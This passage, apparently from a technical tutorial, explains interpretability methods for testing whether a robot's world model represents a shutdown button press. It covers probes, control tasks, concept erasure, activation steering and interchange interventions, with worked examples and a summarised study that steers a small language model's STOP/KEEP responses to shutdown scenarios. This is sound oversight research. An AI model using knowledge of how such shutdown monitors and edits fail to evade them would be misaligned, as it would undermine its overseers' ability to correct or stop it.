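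A world model is even more likely to carry information that its power forecast does not use. If it learned to reconstruct camera frames, it has to encode a pressed button simply because the button is in the picture. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an extreme example of good decoding with poor prediction, using the exact state of a simulated cart and pole as the latent and adding noise to the model's transitions. A linear probe still decoded the state perfectly, but planning with the model earned less reward.

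A probe's direction can also mislead. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found only about 12 per cent overlap between the internal features a truth probe weighted most and those the language model's answer was most sensitive to.

### Control tasks and what they miss

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were unrelated to grammar, the probe had to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

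A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting that layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, a common form of regularisation that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer could more easily use the word's identity.

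Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use the method, defining decodability as selectivity throughout *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. Its known weakness is the assumption that a representation cannot contain what the random labels require. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption and describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task even though other evidence suggested that the probe learned little by itself. A world model's latents also have no words to attach random labels to, so the engineer would have to attach them to something else that recurs, such as the robot's position on the warehouse floor.

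A more serious problem for a shutdown latent is that a probe will have high selectivity even if it reads the operator's presence rather than the press. The latent encodes the operator's presence, which predicts the press far better than it predicts random labels, so the probe will do well on the real labels and badly on the control.

A control that targets the correlate can close this gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can score from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which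 keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. In the warehouse, the engineer would shuffle the press labels among episodes with the same value of O, and separately among those with the same value of A.

### Checks for the shutdown probe

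The two-coordinate example gives the results of these checks for a probe that reads the operator and one that reads the press. The last row compares each probe with an operator probe trained on the same episodes.

| Check | Probe trained with 95% agreement | Probe trained with B and O independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where B and O disagree | 2% | 69% |
| Accuracy minus that of a probe trained on fully shuffled labels | 44 points | 19 points |
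| The same, with labels shuffled within each value of O | 0 points | 19 points |
| Cosine with the operator probe's weights | 0.998 | 0 |

Full shuffling makes the wrong probe look better, so it is useful only as a check on memorisation. Accuracy on separating episodes can also mislead. Klein points out that where the target and correlate always disagree, reversing the correlate gives a perfect score. A probe that reads "nobody at the panel" would pass a test made up only of such episodes, so the engineer should report accuracy in each of the eight cells. Fifty separating episodes are enough to tell 2 per cent from 69, but too few to rank two reasonable probes, because the standard error at 69 per cent is about 6.5 points.

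An engineer who has only the logs for training can still use a few labelled separating episodes to choose among probes. Klein selected probes by their AUROC on development examples where target and correlate disagreed. For one of the models, this lowered the effect of gender edits from 22 to 13 per cent of the gap between the two occupations, while overall AUROC fell by only 0.001. When the candidates included probes trained after subtracting the average effect of gender within each occupation, the effect of gender edits fell to 3 per cent of the gap.

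Another baseline is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the world model, with the same architecture but random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and their probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, within one percentage point of the trained model. If a button press is as easy to decode from the random network as from the trained one, the probe may show only that the button is visible to the camera. Equal accuracy would not rule out a trained representation, since Hewitt and Liang's trained layers were more selective than the random one at similar accuracy.

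The engineer should also measure how well the correlates predict the press without the latent. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model saw a benchmark during training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier based only on surface differences. In the two-coordinate example, a classifier that outputs "pressed" whenever an operator is present scores 95 per cent on the logs, so the latent probe's 94.5 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the latent encodes the press.

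Finally, each correlate needs its own probe, trained on the factorial episodes, where the variables are independent. If the press and operator directions are nearly perpendicular after rescaling, the engineer can edit each one separately. If they overlap, as service and food did in Klein's models, adding more examples of the same kind will not separate them, and an edit along the press direction will also change what the model encodes about the operator.

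## Erasing the direction or pushing along it

After a probe finds a direction w in the latent, the engineer can change the latent along w, run the world model from there, and see whether its forecast of motor power changes. Erasure removes whatever the latent contains along w, while steering adds more of it. Any error in the probe affects both edits. For example, if w mostly encodes the operator, both will mostly change the latent's information about the operator instead of the shutdown.

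### Erasing what a probe has found

To erase a direction, one subtracts the latent's component along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

After this edit, w · h′ is zero on every step, so the probe gives the same output whatever the robot sees. The model's forecast should get worse if it depended on that direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a test on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. A single erasure rarely removes a property, because a new probe can usually find it along another direction. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, erases the directions it uses, and repeats this on the edited latents until a new classifier does little better than always giving the most common answer. The rest of the network then runs on the edited latents.

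Their network was BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. It predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any edit. All figures below are percentages except the number of directions.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
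| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column shows the effect of removing random directions, because any large edit can damage a network. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's latents, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. The result for fine parts of speech is clearer, because erasing them did 44 points more damage than the random edit. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy far above the 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet erasing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasure affected word prediction.

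Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased more than they intended. They gave the network the true value of the erased property as an extra input, retrained its last step, and measured whether accuracy recovered. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations. This check would not help in the warehouse because the press determines the power cut. A retrained forecaster that receives the true value of B will predict the cut perfectly, no matter what else the edit destroyed.

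### How erasure goes wrong in the two-coordinate latent

In the earlier example, h₁ encodes the press faintly and h₂ encodes the operator clearly. Suppose the world model forecasts a power cut whenever h₁ exceeds 0.5, so it does use the press. The probe trained on the logs has weights of 0.07 on h₁ and 0.72 on h₂. Ordinary pressed episodes, with an operator at the panel, have an average latent of (1, 1), and ordinary unpressed episodes, with nobody there, have an average of (0, 0).

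Erasing the probe direction moves (1, 1) to (0.89, −0.09). This removes the operator from the latent, but h₁ stays well above 0.5 and the model still forecasts a power cut. An engineer who trusted the probe would conclude that the model does not use its representation of the press.

Suppose the model forecasts a cut whenever h₂ exceeds 0.5, so h₂ is a correlate that the model uses. The same erasure stops the model from ever forecasting a cut, and the engineer would conclude that it uses the press. Both this conclusion and the previous one are wrong.

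INLP would run a second round, because a new classifier trained on the edited latents can still detect the press with about 67 per cent accuracy. That round would erase the only remaining direction, so both models would fail, as they would after the removal of any two directions.

A later method does the whole job in one step. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average latent. Among all the linear edits that make the averages equal, LEACE is the one that changes the latents least. For a yes-or-no variable its formula reduces to

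h′ = h − ((w · (h − μ)) / (w · c)) c

where μ is the average latent, w holds the least-squares weights, and c holds the covariances of the coordinates with B, which are 0.25 and 0.225 here. LEACE uses w to measure how much to remove, but it subtracts along c, the direction in which the latent actually shifts when B changes. It moves the ordinary pressed episode to (0.45, 0.50) and the ordinary unpressed one to (0.55, 0.50).

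The table gives the accuracy of each model's power forecast on logs in which half the steps are pressed and B and O agree in 95 per cent of steps.

| Edit | Model that reads h₁ (press) | Model that reads h₂ (operator) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 94% |
| Erase the probe direction, fitted to the logs | 68% | 50% |
| LEACE, fitted to the logs | 50% | 50% |
| Either method, fitted to episodes where B and O are independent | 50% | 94% |

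The choice of episodes matters more here than the choice of method. LEACE correctly detects that the first model uses information about the press, but it gives the same result for the model that reads only the operator. Fitting the edit to balanced episodes separates the two models, because w and c then both lie along h₁ and the edit leaves the operator unchanged.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general limit on such edits. When two yes-or-no labels are correlated, an edit that removes all linear information about one, both overall and among examples with the same value of the other label, also removes all linear information about the other. In the example, LEACE fitted to the logs leaves h₁ with an average of 0.45 when an operator presses the button and −0.45 when an operator stands there without pressing it, so the press is still easy to read once O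 is known. He and colleagues found the same kind of leftover information with four image encoders on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and also in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube.

Their remedy is a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each value of the other label. In the warehouse, it would remove the difference a press makes both when an operator is at the panel and when one isn't. In the two-coordinate latent, both differences lie along h₁. The method can work on correlated data, but it needs some steps in which B and O disagree.

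### Scoring the edit before trusting it

An engineer can check what an edit did to the latent before looking at the forecast. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, do this with validation probes, which they train on separate data and do not use to make the edit. They made the target variable independent of the other variable in that data, so that a probe for one would not rely on the other.

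Their scores use the total variation distance δ between two sets of probabilities, which for a yes-or-no variable is just the change in the probability of "yes". Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. For an edit that sets a new value it is

completeness = 1 − δ(P, target)

where P is the validation probe's output after the edit and the target gives the new value a probability of 1. For an erasure, the ideal output is an even spread over the variable's k values:

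completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(P, even spread)

Selectivity measures how well the edit left another variable alone. (Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use the same word for something else.) With Q for the validation probe's output on that other variable,

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before) / m

where m is the largest change possible. Reliability combines the two scores as a harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), where C is completeness and S is selectivity. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but usually poor completeness and therefore poor reliability.

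These scores would have exposed the bad erasure in the two-coordinate latent. On the average pressed episode, the validation probe's probability that the operator is present falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so selectivity and reliability are both about 0. Completeness is less informative because it is 0.81 after the edit but would be 0.76 without it. The press is so faint that its validation probe gives it a probability of only 62 per cent before the edit. An erasure's completeness therefore needs to be compared with the score for the unedited latent.

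Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door". Each method had to target the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and leave that of the other noun ("keys") alone. These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
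|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | pushes the latent across linear classifiers' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | follows a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | the same, with a stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | the same, in repeated small steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases directions one after another | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases a small subspace found by optimisation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

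Both erasure methods came last, and they were the least reliable in nearly every other layer too. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, so the quality of the directions can't explain the gap between them. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives an ordinary sentence, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, and the validation probes were not trained on latents like that. Likewise, a button is either down or up. This is a reason to set a definite value instead of erasing it, as interchange interventions do with values taken from real runs.

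The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more, as one would expect if BERT uses the subject's number.

### Stored but not used

A well-aimed edit's weak effect on the output can be good evidence that the network does not use the information at that point, although a backup copy elsewhere can also hide the effect. This is clearest in small networks because researchers know exactly what the task requires.

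In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, a network must match the type of the most recent bracket still open. Linear probes could partly recover the nesting depth and how far apart two brackets were in the hierarchy. Removing an eight-dimensional subspace that encoded this distance lowered accuracy on long-range brackets by only 0.015, whereas removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 0.485. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 in harder versions of the task, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

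The decodable information may look unused only because the erasure came too late. The probes read latents from the final block, and if the erasure took place there as well, the attention step had already fetched the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same directions from the vectors that compute attention, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, which shows that the network did use those directions earlier. In the warehouse, the engineer should repeat an erasure at several layers before calling a latent unused.

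In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the output of a vision transformer that counts objects. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and recorded whether the predicted count changed accordingly. In the middle layers, copying a single object's activations often changed the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activations there did not change the prediction. For the summary token, which the network uses to make its prediction, probe accuracy also exceeded 90 per cent in the middle layers, but copying the token's activations changed the count only in layers near the end.

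Huang and Chang tentatively attribute this to the timing of attention. In the middle layers, the summary token collects information from the object tokens, so copying the object tokens after that comes too late. If the summary token is copied too early, the information it collects next overwrites the copy. An engineer who chose the layer with the most accurate probe could easily end up with one where the press is readable because the model has finished using it.

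A network can even store the intermediate steps of a sensible calculation without passing them on to its output. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to give a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. The formula divides N by a power of B that depends on the digit's position. A probe recovered this quotient from the position token with an R² of 0.96. However, when they replaced what the output read from that token with values from a run with a different N or a different base, the answer never changed. Values from a run with a different digit position changed the answer to that run's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The output therefore used only the position from that token. Much of the quotient was decodable before training, which suggests that its presence was partly a by-product of mixing the inputs.

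The same gap appears within a single probe. In the study of truth probes mentioned earlier, Tiwari and colleagues erased small sets of internal features from a nine-billion-parameter language model. Erasing features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Erasing features that only the probe was sensitive to changed 6 per cent, and erasing random features changed 1 per cent. Erasing the probe-only features moved the probe's score the most, so a large change in that score is weak evidence that the edit reached anything the model uses.

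### Pushing along the direction

Steering adds a multiple of the probe direction to the latent:

h′ = h + α w / |w|

|w| is the length of w, so α is the distance the latent moves. The engineer would increase α until the robot's model forecasts a shutdown in an ordinary unpressed episode.

With the model that reads h₁ and the probe trained on the logs, this requires a push of about 5.2, because each unit of the push moves h₁ by only a tenth. Ordinary pressed episodes lie 1.09 further along the probe direction than unpressed ones, so the push is about 4.7 times the natural distance. It moves the latent from (0, 0) to (0.5, 5.1). The operator coordinate is then more than twenty standard deviations above its average for an operator at the panel, and nothing the robot could see would produce such a latent.

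The forecast changed because the push was long. A push of that length would flip the forecast along 47 per cent of all directions in this latent, and along another 47 per cent with the sign reversed, so the change does not prove that the model uses this direction as a representation of the press. The toy model also ignores h₂ completely. A real network would pass an unrealistic operator value through many nonlinear steps, and its forecast might change for reasons unrelated to the press.

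Pushing along the same probe direction, within the natural distance of 1.09, does not flip the press-reading model's forecast, which is a fair result because that direction barely contains the press. But a push of only 0.5 flips the operator-reading model, so limiting the size of the push removes one false positive and leaves the other. Refitting the probe on balanced episodes removes both. The new direction lies along h₁, and a push of just over 0.5 along it flips the press-reading model, while no push along it flips the operator-reading model.

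Any steering test should include a comparison with random directions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) steered language models' answers from one category to another, for example changing the country to which a model assigned Paris from France to Germany. They counted a push as successful only if the model then ranked the intended new category above the old one. On Llama 3.1 8B, pushes along the learned directions succeeded 56 per cent of the time, against 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length. This is strong evidence that the direction of the push mattered.

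In their results, decoding was again more reliable than steering. In Qwen3 14B, the method identified the parent categories of organisms from the latents with 80 per cent accuracy, but steering the latents succeeded only 12 per cent of the time.

### Pushing a world model of Atari games

Steering experiments on models of an environment go back to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) edited its activations until a probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions largely followed the altered board. Showing that a model uses a shutdown latent requires this kind of evidence, because the edit has a specific correct result against which to check the model's output.

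Zhang applied the approach to two world models that predict images, IRIS and DIAMOND. DIAMOND generates each new frame by gradually removing noise from an image. He probed every layer of both models with linear probes and small neural networks, using 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the best R² for the ball's position.

| Model and variable | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
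| IRIS, Breakout, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| IRIS, Breakout, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| DIAMOND, Breakout, horizontal | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DIAMOND, Breakout, vertical | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| IRIS, Pong | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| DIAMOND, Pong | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Probes on an untrained model or with shuffled labels did worse than guessing the average. In IRIS, the ball's position became readable mostly before the transformer. The component that turns frames into tokens gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer added 0.02. In DIAMOND, linear probes scored highest at the narrowest part of the network. At one later layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 and a neural network scored 0.91, so a linear search there would have missed the information. Probes could read the game score almost perfectly from both models, but they could also read it, and the paddle's position, from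 the raw pixels.

To test whether IRIS uses the representations found by the probes, Zhang pushed its fifth-layer activations along the probe directions in Breakout and measured the change in the predicted tokens by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The correlation between KL divergence and the size of the push was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle.

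The correlation can't support Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations. KL divergence is zero without a push and can't be negative, and for small pushes it grows roughly with the square of the push's size in any direction that affects the output. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero, the correlation between their size and their square is about 0.97. A meaningless direction could therefore give the same correlation. Zhang's controls (the untrained model, the raw pixels and the shuffled labels) all test the probes, and he reports no pushes in random directions.

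The size of the divergence is more informative than the correlation, but it is hard to interpret. At a push of 40, the KL divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, and Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle. However, equal pushes may not correspond to equal movements on the screen, and he does not compare a push of 40 with the ordinary variation in the latents. In a separate test, he replaced the 16 tokens one at a time. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1. This shows that this part of the picture matters, but it does not identify which variable in it is responsible.

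A stronger version of the experiment would push the ball's latent by the distance between two real positions, check in the decoded frame that only the ball had moved and that it had moved to the second position, and then repeat with pushes of the same length in a few hundred random directions. The warehouse test works the same way, with predicted motor power in place of the ball.

### Steering simulated shutdown choices

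In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) gave a small language model written scenarios in which someone is about to stop a process. The model had to choose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, with the answers in opposite orders.

A classifier first predicted from the model's activations whether a scenario involved a shutdown. On new kinds of scenario, it detected 72 of 96 shutdowns (75 per cent recall) and raised 8 false alarms in 96 scenarios without a shutdown (90 per cent precision). If the classifier detected a shutdown and the model's answer was KEEP, the procedure tried five pushes of increasing size and accepted the first that changed the answer to STOP without disturbing the output too much.

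Detection worked much better than steering. In 84 held-out cases, each a scenario in one answer order, the classifier correctly detected a shutdown and the model preferred KEEP. Steering changed the model's choice in 2 of them, each from a different scenario. In both scenarios the model already chose STOP when the answers came in the other order, so the push may have done little more than tip a choice that depended on the order. The largest push was a fifth of the latent's length. Because the procedure had up to five attempts at each case, Davaripour notes that a baseline with the same number of attempts is needed to know whether the direction contributed anything.

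Even a high success rate would not have shown that the steering direction represents the shutdown event. Davaripour computed the direction from the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for KEEP and STOP, averaged over 24 training scenarios, and not from the detector. Such a gradient gives the direction in which a small push changes the score difference fastest, and it exists for any two answers, whatever the latent encodes. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient of the power forecast points along h₁ in the model that reads the press and along h₂ in the model that reads the operator. An engineer could flip the forecast in both models by pushing along the gradient and still not know which variable the forecast depended on.

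Good completeness and selectivity scores don't solve this problem. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of two language models along the gradient that favours one verb form over another, without using a probe to choose the direction. On agreement sentences like those Canby and colleagues used, the edit's reliability was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep. The validation probes detected a change in the subject's number, although the researchers had targeted only the verb. The final layer is so close to the output that a probe would probably classify a latent about to produce "are" as plural, whether or not the model's representation of the subject had changed.

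The corresponding mistake in the warehouse would be to find a latent for "the power is about to go off" and label it as the button press. The circuit-breaker episodes can reveal this mistake. If the validation probe for B detects a press in those episodes, its completeness score is not evidence about the button.

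## Swapping latents between runs and scoring the result

An interchange intervention copies part of the latent from one run of the world model, the source, into another run, the base. This avoids the problems with erasure, which leaves the latent encoding a button that is neither up nor down, and steering, which can push the latent far from any value the robot's observations could produce. The engineer works out beforehand how the copied value should affect the power forecast, then counts how often the network's forecast matches.

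### When a graph describes a network

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. Here the detailed model is the network, whose variables are its activations, and the simpler one is the warehouse graph with B, O, A and S. The graph abstracts the network if interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(network after edit i) = graph after edit ω(i)

The function τ translates activations into values of the graph's variables, and ω translates an edit to the activations into an edit to those variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) requires the equation to hold for every edit that ω can translate. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) shows that the same consistency condition underlies several definitions in the literature.

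An alignment map, φ, specifies which part of the latent stands for which variable. It is an invertible function that rewrites the latent in new coordinates, some of which the engineer assigns to B. In a small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, two neurons store two yes-or-no inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so changing one neuron affects both inputs. If φ rotates the axes back, each coordinate holds one input, and an experimenter can edit either one alone.

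For a single direction u of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h(b) + (u · h(s) − u · h(b)) u

where h(b) and h(s) are the latents of the base and the source. The edited latent h′ has the source's value along u and the base's values in every other direction.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) made swaps of this kind in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, swapping several directions at once. In their example, the base prompt concerns the month two months after April, and the source prompt concerns the month six months after October. Copying only the starting month from the source run should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The unedited runs should give June and April, so an answer of December can't be a repeat of either.

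The warehouse test is weaker in this respect. Because the power cut follows the press, copying the source's finished power forecast gives the same result as copying the press. Telling the two apart requires the circuit-breaker episodes.

### The procedure

1. Write down what the graph predicts. In both the press graph and the alarm graph, copying B from the source should produce a power cut if and only if someone pressed the button in the source.
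2. Choose the layer, the time step, the part of the latent to swap and the rule for drawing pairs. Both runs should have the same command to drive forward.
3. Run the model on source s up to the chosen step and save φ(h(s)).
4. Run the model on base b up to the same step and compute φ(h(b)).
5. Replace the coordinates of φ(h(b)) assigned to B with those of φ(h(s)), then apply the inverse of φ to get the edited latent h′.
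6. Let the model continue from h′ and record whether it forecasts a power cut. Call this result N(b, s).
7. Compare it with the graph's prediction, C(b, s), which here equals B(s). Score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
8. Repeat for n pairs and average the scores.

The average is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = C(b, s)]

The term in square brackets counts 1 when the two results match and 0 otherwise.

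One reference value for an IIA is the score of a swap that changes nothing. Such a swap is correct whenever base and source already have the same value of B. If presses make up 1 per cent of the logged steps, two randomly drawn steps agree on B 98 per cent of the time, so the swap would have an IIA of 98 per cent. If B is balanced and independent in the two runs, the IIA is 50 per cent.

The other reference value is the network's accuracy without any edit, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports alongside IIA. In the two-coordinate latent, a model that forecasts from the faint press coordinate h₁ is right only 69 per cent of the time, so swapping h₁ gives an IIA of 69 per cent even though h₁ is the right part to swap.

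### Why a copied value is safer than a push

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that interchange interventions use only values the network reaches on actual inputs. The earlier steering test had to push the latent 4.7 times the natural distance to change a forecast, whereas a swap between an ordinary pressed episode and an ordinary unpressed one moves it along the probe direction by only the natural distance on average.

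The edited latent can still combine values that rarely occur together in the training logs. For example, copying the press from an ordinary emergency stop into a run with nobody at the panel creates a press with no operator. The factorial episodes include real plunger presses, so the edited latent can be compared with the latents from those presses. If it lies much further from them than they lie from each other, the swap has created an artificial state, and its result is weak evidence.

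Swapping latents also doesn't require the engineer to decide which number means "pressed". *PLOT* (2026) points out that such a procedure specifies an intervention but doesn't translate neural values into values of the variable. An agent that uses swaps to plan under do(button = pressed) would need a saved latent from a real press to copy in.

### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that interchange interventions also appear in this analysis. In the warehouse, the cause is the press, the mediator is the candidate latent and the effect is the predicted power cut.

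Take a matched pair of runs that differ only in the press, with x = 1 for the pressed run and x = 0 for the other. Let M(x) be the value of the candidate latent in run x. Let Y(x, m) be the forecast, 1 for a cut and 0 for none, when the candidate latent is set to m and everything else comes from run x. Then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

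The indirect effect is the change caused by swapping the candidate latent's value from a pressed source run into an unpressed base run. The direct effect is the change that remains when someone presses the button but the candidate latent keeps its unpressed value. It includes every effect of the press that doesn't pass through the candidate, such as effects through the rest of the latent.

Suppose there is no noise. If the model forecasts from h₁, the total effect is 1. With h₁ as the mediator, the indirect effect is 1 and the direct effect is 0; with h₂ as the mediator, the values are reversed. If the model forecasts from the operator coordinate h₂ instead, the total effect is 0, because the matched runs have the same operator. For this second model, comparing an ordinary emergency stop with ordinary work would give a total effect of 1 passing entirely through h₂, but that would be the joint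 effect of a press and an operator's arrival.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. For example, a network might store two copies of the press and forecast a cut if either copy is on. The total effect is then 1, but the direct and indirect effects for one copy are also 1 each. If the network instead forecasts a cut only if both copies are on, the total is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

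Swapping one copy gives an IIA of 75 per cent in both networks, because the swap fails for only one of the four combinations of pressed and unpressed runs. It fails to remove a forecast cut in the either-copy network and fails to produce one in the both-copies network, so the engineer should report the two directions separately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines two inputs as consistent only if swaps succeed in both directions.

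### Worked scores for the two-coordinate latent

The next table leaves out noise. Presses occur in half the logged steps, B and O agree in 95% of them, and the engineer draws base and source independently. The model predicts the operator's presence from h₂ in every row.

| Part swapped | Power forecast depends on | IIA, pairs from the logs | IIA, separating sources | Predicted operator stays as in the base |
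|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | h₁ (press) | 50% | 50% | no |
| h₂ | h₂ (operator) | 95% | 0% | no |
| Whole latent | h₁ (press) | 100% | 100% | no |
| Whole latent | h₂ (operator) | 95% | 0% | no |
| h₁ | h₁ (press) | 100% | 100% | yes |
| h₁ | h₂ (operator) | 50% | 50% | yes |

Scaled to length 1, the direction of the probe trained on the logs is about (0.097, 0.995). Ordinary pressed and unpressed episodes lie 1.09 apart along it, so a swap moves h₁ by 0.097 × 1.09, or about 0.11. That takes h₁ from 0 to 0.11 or from 1 to 0.89, and no forecast changes because h₁ never crosses the threshold of 0.5. The swap is right only when the two runs already agree on B, so its IIA is 50 per cent, which is chance for balanced pairs. With the noise restored, the IIA rises to about 52 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for swapping h₁. The model does use the press, and the score is low because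 the engineer swapped the wrong direction.

When the forecast depends on h₂, the operator coordinate, swapping h₂ makes the forecast follow the source's operator, but under the graph it should follow the source's press. The two agree in 95 per cent of ordinary sources and in no separating source, so IIA is 95 per cent on the logs and 0 per cent on separating sources. A score of 0 is more informative than a score of 50 because it shows that the swap controlled the forecast every time and always made it follow the operator.

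The source has to be the separating episode. Using a separating episode as the base does not help, because the swap overwrites the base's operator coordinate, so an ordinary source would still give an IIA of 100 per cent.

Swapping the whole latent reproduces the source's forecast if the next prediction depends only on the latent and the shared drive command. For a model that forecasts correctly from the press, IIA is then perfect even on separating sources, but this doesn't show where in the latent the press is encoded.

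*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how large or late swaps lose their value as evidence. It tests a published account of how GPT-2, an early language model, works out which of two people a sentence should name next. It compares a version of GPT-2 trained to concentrate the relevant circuit, a version with that circuit frozen, and the unmodified model. Swapping the components that write the chosen name gave IIAs of 0.995, 0.985 and 0.995, respectively. Swapping components for an earlier step gave 0.930, 0.735 and 0.645. Swapping the whole circuit saturated the score, so that test served only as a control.

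Narrow swaps at successive layers can show where a model represents a variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting month with nearly 100 per cent accuracy just before one component of layer 18. Just after that component, accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps of the answer began to work. The warehouse engineer might similarly find that an early layer encodes the press and a later one encodes only that the power is about to go off.

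A high IIA on ordinary pairs shows that the network uses something in the swapped part, but only pairs with separating sources can show that this something is the press.

### Rival explanations that score alike

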